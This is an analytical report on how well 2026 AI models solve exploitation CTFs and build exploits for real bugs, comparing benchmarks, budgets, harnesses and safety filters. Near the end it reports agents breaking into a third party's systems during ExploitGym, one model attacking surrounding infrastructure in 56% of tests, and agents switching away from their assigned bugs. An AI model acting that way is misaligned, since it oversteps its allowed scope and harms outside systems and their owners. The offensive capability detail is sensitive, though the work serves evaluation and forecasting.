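A single case involving the Linux kernel supports this. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes using an agent to develop an exploit for a hardened kernel. The agent tried known approaches that did not suit how the kernel was managing its memory, and discovered the mismatch only when they failed. After a human expert explained the state of memory and suggested a suitable approach, the agent made progress, and the team completed the exploit. The expert supplied the kind of information that Fujiwara's agents lacked.

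### More time and logs of earlier failures

Fujiwara and colleagues then doubled the time per attempt to 120 minutes to test whether the agents could solve the remaining challenges with more time. Claude's total rose from 11 to 16, and Codex's rose from 16 to 23, or 82% of the set. The hardest heap and kernel challenges stayed unsolved.

Some of the gain may have come from a second attempt, since the researchers reran only unsolved challenges. Even so, many of the original failures were clearly due to the 60-minute limit. Two hours is also short compared with competitions, which often last a day or two.

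For eight of the hardest challenges, the researchers gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts. Success per attempt, averaged over both agents, rose from 2% to 26%, and the agents solved five more challenges. A rerun without the logs would probably also have beaten 2%, because the researchers had chosen challenges on which the agents had done badly, but it is unlikely to have reached 26%. The logs apparently helped the agents abandon strategies that had already failed.

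An attacker working on a private copy of a program can easily do both. The original 39% and 57% therefore underestimate what a patient attacker could have achieved with these models. However, they overstate the models' reliability, because they count a challenge as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Even with the logs, about three in four attempts at the hard challenges failed.

### Reports from live contests in 2026

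Players' accounts of the same period describe much stronger results. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid et al., 2026) reports that language models solved all but one of the pwn challenges at the 2026 qualifier for DiceCTF, a well-regarded contest with a particularly difficult pwn category. The unsolved challenge, which involved the Linux kernel, was the hardest in the category. A year earlier, Claude had solved nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier.

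The DiceCTF report is an observation by one of the paper's authors, who competes in binary exploitation. It does not specify the challenges, the models, the cost or how much people helped. Other players' comments are broadly consistent with it. On CTFtime (2026), where players rate contests, one player wrote that all but three challenges in the whole event were "sloppable", slang for solvable by AI alone.

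Newer models are unlikely to explain the difference from Fujiwara's results. The qualifier took place on 7 and 8 March, a month before Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview, so most teams probably used models of about the same generation as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The conditions differed far more than the models. Teams had 24 hours, could run several models at once and could step in when an agent got stuck. One player needed 12 hours for a Linux kernel challenge, according to *dicectf 2026 corkelslop* (2026), while Fujiwara's agents had an hour per attempt. Budgets can also be large, and Macaulay and colleagues mention a team that reportedly spent about $8,000 on model credits at a European contest in October 2025.

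The DiceCTF report also pools the efforts of many teams, so the claim that models solved nearly every pwn challenge is compatible with a low success rate for each agent. If 30 teams each run an agent with an independent 10% chance of solving a challenge, at least one will succeed about 96% of the time.

Luck across many teams is a much weaker explanation for solves on easier challenges. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 16 teams solved every challenge at BSidesSF 2026, a contest of easy to medium difficulty, and that at least 25 teams solved each one. The year before, only the winning team had come close to solving everything. The writer found that Opus 4.6 could solve almost every challenge, including tough pwn ones, with a one-line instruction and occasional steering. So many complete scores imply that agents often succeeded, yet Opus 4.6 solved 39% of Fujiwara's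 set. Difficulty probably explains much of the gap between the two results, and extra time and human help probably explain some of the rest.

Include Security adds that AI still could not by itself solve most challenges at the hardest contests, such as hxp and DEF CON. But its examples date from August and December 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of spring 2026.

DiceCTF is probably the better guide for forecasting what a well-funded team can achieve, because real attackers also choose their tools, retry and step in. Fujiwara's study is better evidence of how reliable an agent is by itself, since it counts the failures and limits the attempts. Both show that agents still could not solve the hardest kernel challenges in March.

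Macaulay and colleagues say that frontier models now reliably solve most standard stack and heap challenges, whereas Fujiwara's agents solved 2 of 14 heap challenges. This difference may arise partly because Macaulay and colleagues are describing only standard challenges. They attribute the models' success to the number of write-ups on common challenge types, and a challenge released after a model's training cutoff can still closely resemble older ones whose solutions are in the training data. Learning from these solutions is less of a flaw than memorizing flags, because human players also learn from write-ups and real bugs often resemble earlier ones. However, results on familiar heap challenges may not carry over to unusual ones.

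Macaulay and colleagues also describe mid-2026, when stronger models were available. In a May essay, *The CTF scene is dead*, an experienced competitor writes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro can solve heap challenges rated "Insane", the top difficulty on the practice site HackTheBox, from a single prompt. The programs in these challenges leak no addresses, so they test the stage where Fujiwara's agents most often stopped. Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, makes a similar claim about medium-hard challenges in general. OtterSec, Debono's company, sponsors contests and is funding formats that AI cannot dominate so easily.

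Neither writer reports the number of attempts or failures, so these accounts show that newer models can solve hard heap challenges but not how often. Rerunning Fujiwara's seven heap challenges would give a direct comparison with the earlier models, but it would be a less reliable test than the original because the solutions have been public since early 2026 and newer models may have trained on them.

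## Working exploits for real software bugs in 2026

During 2026, the strongest models went from almost never writing working exploits for known bugs in real software to doing so for a sizeable minority of them. On ExploitGym, the test with the widest range of software, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 of 898 bugs and Mythos Preview on 157, or 17.5%. By autumn, GPT-6 Astra had reached 42.4%. Part of the rise after May is probably due to changed test conditions, since GPT-5.5's score nearly doubled between two reports. The gains from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra are better supported because they appear in several tests.

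### Why evaluators moved from puzzles to real bugs

By April 2026, the older tests barely distinguished strong models from much stronger ones. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran, and Anthropic concluded in Mythos Preview's system card that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the best models. CyberGym, which requires only a crash, still separated the two, with Opus 4.6 scoring 67% and Mythos Preview 83%. But by June the scores were close together, with GPT-5.5 at 81.8%, Mythos 5 at 83.8%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, at 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

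When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Cheng and colleagues knew of no public exploit benchmark hard enough to measure it. Instead, they had the model search for unknown flaws and build exploits for them. This showed that the model could do so, but it gave no success rate to compare with other models' rates. ExploitGym and ExploitBench appeared within several weeks. On ExploitGym, the scores of the two Claude models that had tied on Cybench differed by a factor of ten.

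Results on real bugs are also more relevant to forecasts about attackers. Opus 4.6 solved 39% of Fujiwara's recent CTF challenges but exploited only 1.7% of the bugs in ExploitGym. In the Linux kernel, it solved three of six CTF challenges but exploited only one of 193 real bugs. These rates are not strictly comparable, because Opus 4.6 had three attempts at each CTF challenge and one at each real bug, and an unknown number of the real bugs, unlike flaws planted for a CTF, cannot be exploited by anyone. Even so, a forecast based on the kernel CTF challenges would have greatly overestimated how well the model would do on real kernel bugs.

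### How ExploitGym works

For each bug, Wang and colleagues give the agent the program's source code and build scripts, the compiled program, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it. They normally withhold the fix because it would reveal the bug's cause. The agent develops its exploit against a separate copy of the program, which it can reset when an attempt leaves it in a bad state. The agent cannot read the flag with its ordinary permissions. In the application and V8 tasks, it has to make the vulnerable program run a small helper that can read the flag. In the kernel tasks, it has to break out of its restricted environment through the kernel, because even administrator rights inside that environment are not enough.

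Because the researchers supply the triggering input, the agent can skip the first of Fujiwara's five stages and most of the second. The researchers also switched off the mitigations in the main run, which makes the third stage, the address leak, easier or unnecessary. The main scores therefore mostly measure whether a model can build primitives from a bug and use them to take control.

The 520 application bugs come from 161 projects. Most are from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually feeds open-source programs unusual inputs to make them crash. Other bugs in the same projects came from sources such as code audits and had no triggering input, so the researchers had Opus 4.6 write one for each and checked it by hand. For V8, the researchers tried to reproduce 403 candidate bugs and kept 185. The 193 kernel bugs come from syzbot, an automated testing system for the Linux kernel, and from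 kernelCTF, a Google programme that collects working kernel exploits.

Only the kernelCTF bugs come with evidence that they can be exploited. Nobody has established how many of the others can be, so the highest achievable score is unknown, and the 17.5% is a share of all the bugs, including any that can't be exploited. An advantage of using bugs without published exploits is that a model cannot have memorized the solutions. This does not apply to the kernelCTF bugs, which have public write-ups.

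Each model had one attempt of up to two hours per bug, so the scores are single-attempt success rates, unlike Anthropic's older results with 30 attempts per challenge. Each model worked in the coding agent that its developer recommends, except GLM-5.1, which used Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers provided no specialized exploitation tools.

One of GPT-5.4's runs shows how much more a working exploit requires than a crash. The bug was in V8 and was discovered in October 2025, after the model's training cutoff. The supplied input crashed only a debug build, a version with extra internal checks, and caused a harmless error in the normal one. The agent worked out what condition had made the check fail and found another input that made the normal version read memory it should not have. It used this to build a way to read any memory address, then took control of the program and retrieved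 the flag. GPT-5.4 could not do the same with V8's defences switched on.

### ExploitGym results by model and target

The table shows how many bugs each model exploited with mitigations off, counting only exploits that used the intended bug. Gemini 3.1 Pro is from Google, and GLM-5.1 is an earlier version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3.

| Model | Applications (520) | V8 (185) | Kernel (193) | All (898) | Share |
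|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.4% |

Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but exploited fewer than half as many bugs. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each bug, compared with 67 minutes for Opus 4.6, and in the logs it often stopped early after judging the bug unexploitable. Its lower score is probably due more to stopping early than to a lack of ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro also often stopped early after judging a bug unexploitable.

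Mythos Preview may have had a small advantage. Wang and colleagues say it had an extra file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical for all models. Anthropic itself ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Better instructions could plausibly explain part of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, but they are unlikely to explain its tenfold lead over Opus 4.6.

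The two best models exploited V8 bugs with the defences off at about the same rate as application bugs. Mythos Preview exploited 20.5% of the V8 bugs and 20.6% of the application bugs, and GPT-5.5 exploited 14.6% and 13.7%. Wang and colleagues call V8 substantially harder, and agents exploited more application bugs in total, but ExploitGym has nearly three times as many application bugs as V8 bugs. The choice of V8 bugs may have raised the V8 rates, because agents did better on V8 bugs that people had reported than on those found by automated testing, and people tend to report the more serious ones.

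The models differed most clearly on kernel bugs. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 and Mythos Preview 12, while no other model exploited more than one. Everything running on a machine shares the kernel's heap, so its layout keeps shifting for reasons the agent cannot see. This same hidden-state problem stopped Fujiwara's agents on heap challenges. Many kernel bugs also depend on timing that the attacker only partly controls, and a kernel crash gives little information about its cause. OpenAI's kernel successes rose from one with GPT-5.4 to 22 with GPT-5.5, a much steeper increase than on the other targets.

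GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both exploited 91 of the bugs, and at least one of them exploited 186. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two models use different strategies. They may, but each model had only one attempt per bug, so luck alone would make their results differ. Either way, an attacker with access to both models would get more working exploits than with either one alone.

GPT-5.5's runs cost an estimated $34.55 per bug, including failures, or roughly $260 per working exploit. Each working exploit cost about $420 with GPT-5.4 and $1,300 with Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5's successful runs took 50 minutes on average. The models were given a known bug and an input that triggers it, and the defences were off, so an attack on an up-to-date system would cost more.

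### Anthropic's Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests

Anthropic built its own exploit test from bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine. Mozilla fixed all of them in Firefox 148. Opus 4.6 was much better at finding these bugs than at exploiting them. Anthropic reports that the model produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts and describes the model's success rate at building exploits by itself as near 0%.

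The system card for Mythos Preview gives the design. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and gave each model five attempts at each category, or 250 in all. The agent worked in a container with the JavaScript engine and a harness that imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages. It had to write an exploit that read a secret and copied it to another directory, which JavaScript alone cannot do. The container lacked the browser's process sandbox and other outer defences, so a success meant control of the JavaScript engine but not of a computer running Firefox. The percentages in the card correspond to these counts:

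| Model | Full code execution | Partial success | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 239 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 36 | 212 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 181 | 29 | 40 |

For Mythos Preview, a partial success meant gaining control of a register, one of the processor's small internal storage slots, without running code. Opus 4.6 reached at least that point, or a similar one, in 38 attempts and completed the exploit in two of them. Mythos Preview reached it in 210 attempts and completed the exploit in 181. Much of Mythos Preview's improvement therefore came from completing a larger share of the exploits it started, in addition to starting more of them.

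This test comes closer than ExploitGym to measuring reliability because it repeats every task. Mythos Preview's 72.4% is its average chance of success per attempt, which few other published results on real software give so directly. The test is a weaker measure of how many different bugs the model can exploit. Several categories of crash may share an underlying bug, and Anthropic reported a second set of results with the top two bugs removed, which suggests that those two accounted for many of the successes. A model that reliably exploits a few very useful bugs could score well here and still fail on most bugs in ExploitGym.

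Anthropic's other internal test uses roughly a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. ExploitGym is a separate test that also draws on OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic's models try to produce the worst crash they can in each project, and Anthropic grades the result on five levels of severity, from a basic crash to a complete control-flow hijack. The models are not assigned a bug, so their scores also depend on finding a promising one. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview also outperformed earlier models on this test.

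The September system card for Mythos 5.1 includes the same two tests. Anthropic reports that the model substantially outperforms Opus 5 on Firefox 147, OSS-Fuzz, ExploitGym and ExploitBench. It makes a much weaker claim about Mythos 5, which it says Mythos 5.1 equals or outperforms across Anthropic's internal cyber tests.

### Scores for models released since June

OpenAI began publishing higher ExploitGym scores in June. Neowin reports them as 25.95% for GPT-5.5 and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. In the original paper, GPT-5.5 scored 13.4%, or 120 of 898 bugs, while its new score corresponds to 233. A looser rule about which bug counts could not explain the whole increase, because GPT-5.5 captured only 210 flags by any route in the paper's tests. OpenAI presumably gave the model more time or otherwise changed the setup, so scores from the paper and from OpenAI's later announcements belong in separate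 series.

In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives these ExploitGym results:

| Model | ExploitGym |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |

Each figure is the model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. OpenAI removed a six-hour limit for its own two models, though it thinks this had little effect because they work quickly. The 12-point lead over Mythos 5.1 is too large to be explained by the removal of the limit alone.

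If OpenAI used all 898 bugs and the paper's scoring rules, Astra exploited about 380 of them. The models in the paper had together exploited 239, including in some longer runs. Astra would then have exploited at least 140 bugs that none of those models had, so many of the earlier failures were on exploitable bugs and came from the limits of the models or their time budgets.

The rise since June is smaller when specialized models are included. GPT-5.5-Cyber had already scored 39.5%, well above the 30.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer general model. In August OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed both on ExploitGym, as quoted in Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). The general models gained 12 points from Sol to Astra, but the best score from any OpenAI model rose by at most three points between June and Astra's release. Some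 of the specialized models' advantage may come from fewer refusals, in which case the general models could already do more than their scores suggested.

Progress was easier to see on complete browser attacks, which must also get past the outer sandbox that the Firefox test and ExploitGym's V8 tasks leave out. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026) reported that Sol had found bugs and built exploit primitives in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, but had not produced a full working attack by itself. In August, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown V8 flaws that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape the browser's sandbox. People directed that work, so it does not show that the model could have done it alone.

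Astra's browser attack, which OpenAI reported on 1 September, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. Its operating-system attack gave an ordinary user account administrator privileges. OpenAI concluded that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. One way to meet that threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention. OpenAI gives no success rate for these expert-led assessments, so they show that Astra can carry out such attacks but not how often it succeeds.

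According to OpenAI, agents working on ExploitGym broke into a third party's systems in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then built tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of the assigned program. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra, which was not involved in the incident, never did. ExploitGym scores leave out such behaviour, because the judging agent is supposed to reject a flag obtained by a shortcut. But the incident is evidence that agents could already compromise systems that nobody had prepared as a test.

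*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside company Irregular, reports a larger difference between Sol and Astra than ExploitGym showed. Across ten long simulated attacks, Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's was 27%. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten attacks.

Both models already did well on Irregular's shorter Atomic Challenges, and the gap between them was small. Astra also found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device that let an app with permission to read text messages change or delete them.

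Most of the evidence on the November models concerns skills related to exploit building, not exploit building itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in coding and reasoning, which exploit building requires. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, adds that Anthropic measured better vulnerability discovery. Opus 4.6's record on Firefox shows why better vulnerability discovery need not mean better exploits.

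The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a network test from 1 December. The evaluators built a simulated company network without planting any route into it and had specialists review its security. Both Astra models solved it with their cyber safeguards disabled. Finding a way through a network can depend on stolen passwords or bad settings as much as on memory corruption, so the result is weak evidence of how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on ExploitGym.

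### Gains that appear in more than one test

The next table compares the three tests. Each date is when the model was released or when its scores were announced. The first ExploitGym column gives results from the original two-hour runs, and the second gives results from OpenAI's later announcements. The Firefox column counts full code execution.

| Date, 2026 | Model | ExploitGym, original runs | ExploitGym, later figures | Firefox 147 | OSS-Fuzz |
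|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | | 2 of 250 | |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 6.0% | | | |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% | | 181 of 250 | above earlier Claude models |
| April to May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | | | |
| April to May | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | 26.0% | | |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | | 28.4% | | |
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | | 39.5% | | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | | 30.3% | | |
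| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | | above GPT-5.5-Cyber | | |
| By September | Claude Opus 5 | | 22.0% | | |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | | 30.4% | above Opus 5 | above Opus 5 |
| Autumn | GPT-6 Astra | | 42.4% | | |

The gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview has the broadest support, appearing in all three tests and in ExploitBench. Anthropic ran the Claude models in all four, but outside researchers designed two of the tests, and the ExploitBench team checked the results. The gain ranges from tenfold on ExploitGym to ninetyfold on Firefox. A forecast can safely assume a large jump in spring 2026 but should not take either multiple as the rate of progress.

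Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol also appears in several tests, including Irregular's. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and Sol scored 78.5%. Those percentages may not be comparable with the earlier counts. In June, OpenAI called Sol competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but Mythos Preview had run its own code on only 44% of the bugs. Sol's 78.5% may therefore reflect different scoring or more generous settings.

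Astra scored 39.0% on OpenAI's set of 20 recent V8 bugs, while Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI attributes Sol's low score to a limit of 300 turns and reports 11.5% when Sol hit fewer limits, but Astra's score is still more than three times as high. Since 39.0% of 20 is not a whole number, the score is presumably an average over repeated attempts, so it reflects how reliably Astra exploits these bugs as well as how many it can exploit at all.

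Mythos 5.1's lead over Opus 5 also appears in four tests, but both models were available at the same time, so the lead is little evidence of how fast models are improving. Mythos 5.1 scores only two percentage points higher than Mythos 5 on ExploitGym, or about 18 bugs if the test covered all 898, and chance could account for much of that. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 is much larger. The evidence for it comes only from ExploitGym, but the lead appears there for applications, V8 and the kernel.

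## Whether scores from different tests and budgets can be compared

Binary-exploitation scores from 2023 to 2026 can't be treated as a single trend. Evaluators changed the tests and conditions too often, and some of those changes can double a model's score or cut it to zero. Several gains between individual models are still valid, including those from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

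Two scores can share a line if the evaluators kept six conditions the same:

1. Tasks: the models face the same challenges, with the same information and the same defences.
2. Attempts: each model gets the same number of tries, and the score counts them in the same way.
3. Budget: each run stops at the same limit on time, text, steps or money.
4. Harness: the models work with equivalent tools and instructions.
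5. Safeguards: refusals and safety filters interfere equally, or not at all.
6. Success rule: the same result counts as a solve.

Few published pairs of scores match on all six conditions. When a condition differs, the next step is to find an experiment that changed only that condition and compare its effect with the gap between the scores. A difference that might double a score can't explain a tenfold gap, but it could explain a gap of three points. If the higher-scoring model was tested under worse conditions, the conditions don't explain its lead. The last step is to check whether chance could explain the gap.

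Scores listed under the same model name can also come from different versions of the model. Epoch AI points out that two versions of Mythos Preview exist, an early internal one and the stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Some evaluators tested the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, and this contributed to the dispute over whether Mythos Preview was a real advance.

### Different tasks

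With the V8 engine's defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of ExploitBench's 41 V8 bugs (44%) to run its own code. On ExploitGym, it exploited 38 of 185 V8 bugs (21%) with the defences off, and 17 of those 38 (9% of the 185) when it tried again with them on. With defences on, the same model's score on the same engine was therefore almost five times as high on ExploitBench as on ExploitGym.

Differences between the tasks explain much of this. Lee and Brumley showed the model the patch for each bug and gave it three attempts, while Wang and colleagues withheld the patch and allowed one attempt. ExploitBench also uses bugs that researchers know or strongly suspect to be exploitable, whereas the ExploitGym team told Epoch AI privately that they think 60–70% of their bugs allow code execution with the defences off. At 65%, the highest possible score would be about 584 bugs, and Mythos Preview's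 157 would be 27% of that maximum, compared with 17.5% of all the bugs. This adjustment matters when comparing an ExploitGym percentage with a CTF score, but it does not change the ratio between two models' scores on ExploitGym.

Epoch AI's index puts about fifteen cyber benchmarks on one scale, using models tested on several of them to link the results. This is a reasonable way to measure cyber ability in general, but the index cannot provide the missing trend for binary exploitation because its benchmarks include web attacks, smart contracts and simulated networks.

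### How much nine challenges can show

Claude Sonnet 4 solved three of the nine pwn challenges in Anthropic's private suite, and Claude Opus 4 solved five. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of underlying solve rates that are reasonably consistent with such a result. For x solves in n challenges, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For a score of three out of nine, the 95% Wilson interval for the true solve rate runs from about 12% to 65%. For five out of nine, it runs from about 27% to 81%. Any rate between about 27% and 65% is therefore consistent with both scores.

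Two models can differ even if their intervals overlap, and comparing them on shared challenges can detect smaller differences. That does not help here. In the most favourable case, Opus 4 solved the same three challenges as Sonnet 4 and two more, but if the models were equally good, both extra solves would go to Opus 4 a quarter of the time. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference between solve rates of 33% and 56%, an evaluator would need roughly 75 challenges for each model, if each had its own set, and even NYU CTF Bench has only 39.

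ExploitGym is large enough to distinguish Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. The confidence intervals for their success rates overlap slightly (15% to 20% for Mythos Preview and 11% to 16% for GPT-5.5), but both models tried the same 898 bugs, so their results can be compared bug by bug. Of the bugs that only one of them exploited, Mythos Preview exploited 66 and GPT-5.5 exploited 29. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times.

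Small sets are also risky because progress is uneven across tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A set of nine could easily contain several of those tasks.

### Extra attempts

On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 bugs in the main runs and on 16 in a second set of runs with coaching messages. Each set allowed three attempts per bug. Cheng and colleagues report 21 bugs, which comes from pooling the two sets. Comparing that figure with another model's best of three would give Mythos Preview twice as many attempts.

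*CT0* (2026), a paper about a cybersecurity model, argues that a best-of-several score cannot be plotted on the same axis as a single-attempt score at a fixed budget. That is the right rule for drawing a trend line, but such scores can still show which model is better. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to solve a Cybench challenge in one attempt than Opus 4.1 was in ten. The extra attempts favoured Opus 4.1, so Sonnet 4.5's lead is secure, although its size is unclear.

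### Time and token limits

Wang and colleagues also ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on ExploitGym for six hours per bug, rather than the standard two. Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 exploits within the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours and never clearly levelled off. Its tenfold lead at two hours would have been smaller at half an hour and larger at six hours, so a fixed time limit can understate the newer model's ability.

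The longer runs raised the number of bugs exploited by at least one model from 190 to 239. Almost all of the 49 additions presumably came from Mythos Preview. If the researchers started those runs from scratch, some additions may reflect a second attempt rather than the extra time.

A time limit also favours fast models. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 made about 5.4 calls (requests to the model) per minute and Mythos Preview about 2.8, so GPT-5.5 could take nearly twice as many steps in the same two hours. Lee and Brumley therefore limited ExploitBench runs to 300 turns, each a round of thinking plus a tool call. They object to time limits because turn counts on ExploitGym varied eightfold between models. Most of that variation comes from Opus 4.7, which often quit early. Without it, the counts vary by a factor of about two and a half. A time limit still distorts the comparison, but less than they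 suggest. A turn limit disadvantages models that work in many small steps.

Evaluators can also limit tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested ten models on 71 CTF tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at the limit. In an earlier post, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI reported that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The larger runs cost about $10 on average, a small sum for a serious attacker.

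The token budget affects how fast models appear to improve, as well as how well they score. AISI measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and estimates the length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, called its time horizon. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon from about two hours to 14. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and every 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

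A larger token budget does not help every model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an unnamed model that regularly used up its budget on Cybench but gained almost nothing from a larger one. It may have been spending tokens on unproductive approaches. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that Cybench scores rose with spending, but very unevenly. Adding a fixed amount to an old score therefore cannot correct for a larger budget.

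Equal budgets only partly solve the problem of comparing scores. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for tracking progress, because without it the models solve so much of the suite that their horizons cannot be calculated. The limit allows a fair comparison at that budget but understates what the models can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations across a wide range of budgets under the same rules. *Beyond Success Rate* favours a method that takes little compute: counting how many finished runs would have succeeded under a lower limit. This keeps the model, the task and the random variation in each run the same across limits.

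All of these CTF suites mix binary exploitation with other skills. The ExploitGym curves are the best direct evidence on memory corruption, but they cover only two models.

### Coaching and vendor tools

Lee and Brumley measured the effect of the harness by running the same models on the same 41 bugs in different setups. In the coached runs, the harness sent a message when a model had gone 50 turns without submitting anything for grading, when it had used 75% of its turns, and when it tried to stop early. The table counts the bugs on which a model gained controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox (the engine-primitive stage) in at least one of three attempts.

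| Model | Plain harness | With coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.5 without coaching but much lower with it. Much of Gemini's drop probably had a technical cause, because its coached runs had about three times as many failed requests to Google's servers, and those failures ended runs early. With coaching, Gemini also reached the repaired code on only 29 bugs, down from 40 without it, although this is the easiest step and the prompt showed it where to look. The result is therefore weak evidence that coaching confuses Gemini, but it shows that a fault in the test setup can look like a lack of ability.

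GPT-5.5 also did better in OpenAI's Codex CLI, reaching the engine-primitive stage on 20 bugs at about $10 per run instead of $51. It ran its own code on one bug, which it had not done in the plain harness. Cheng and colleagues report two bugs for the same setup, perhaps because the public leaderboard had changed by then. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18, so the harness cannot account for the gap between it and GPT-5.5. Differences of a few bugs between the public models are much less reliable.

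A change of harness also interrupts a series of scores that might have been useful for studying reasoning models. OpenAI has long run a set of professional-level challenges from NYU CTF Bench, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI rebuilt the harness after o3 and used the new version from GPT-5 onwards. Epoch AI treats the results from the two versions as separate tests.

### Models that stop, refuse or get blocked

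A model that declines to try a challenge gets the same zero as one that tries and fails. Opus 4.7 scored below the older Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym partly because it stopped early. Wang and colleagues also ran Opus 4.6 at the highest reasoning effort but Opus 4.7 at a lower one, because Opus 4.7 gave up so often. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which model is better at building exploits. ExploitBench's prompt, by contrast, includes an instruction not to give up.

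GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1 refused 23. If GPT-5.4 had succeeded on all 36, its total would have risen from 54 to 90, still well below GPT-5.5's 120. At its usual success rate, it would have succeeded on only about two of them.

Safety filters, which developers place around a model to block dangerous requests, had a far larger effect. The main ExploitGym runs took place under programmes that switch these filters off for approved researchers. GPT-5.5 scored 13.4% in those runs, but zero when Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on. The filters blocked 88.2% of its attempts before it had used any tool, and the rest while it was still exploring.

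The right score for a forecast depends on the attacker. The unfiltered score better measures what the model can do, and it applies to an attacker with approved access or a comparable unfiltered model. The score of zero applies to an ordinary user who asks directly. It may be too low for a determined attacker, because the researchers used only their default prompt and did not try to get around the filters.

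### Any working exploit or only the intended one

On ExploitGym, capturing the flag counts as a success only if the agent used the assigned bug. Some agents found a more useful bug nearby and switched to it. A few decided the assigned bug was hopeless and searched the program for another.

| Model | Flags captured | Used the intended bug | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
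| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
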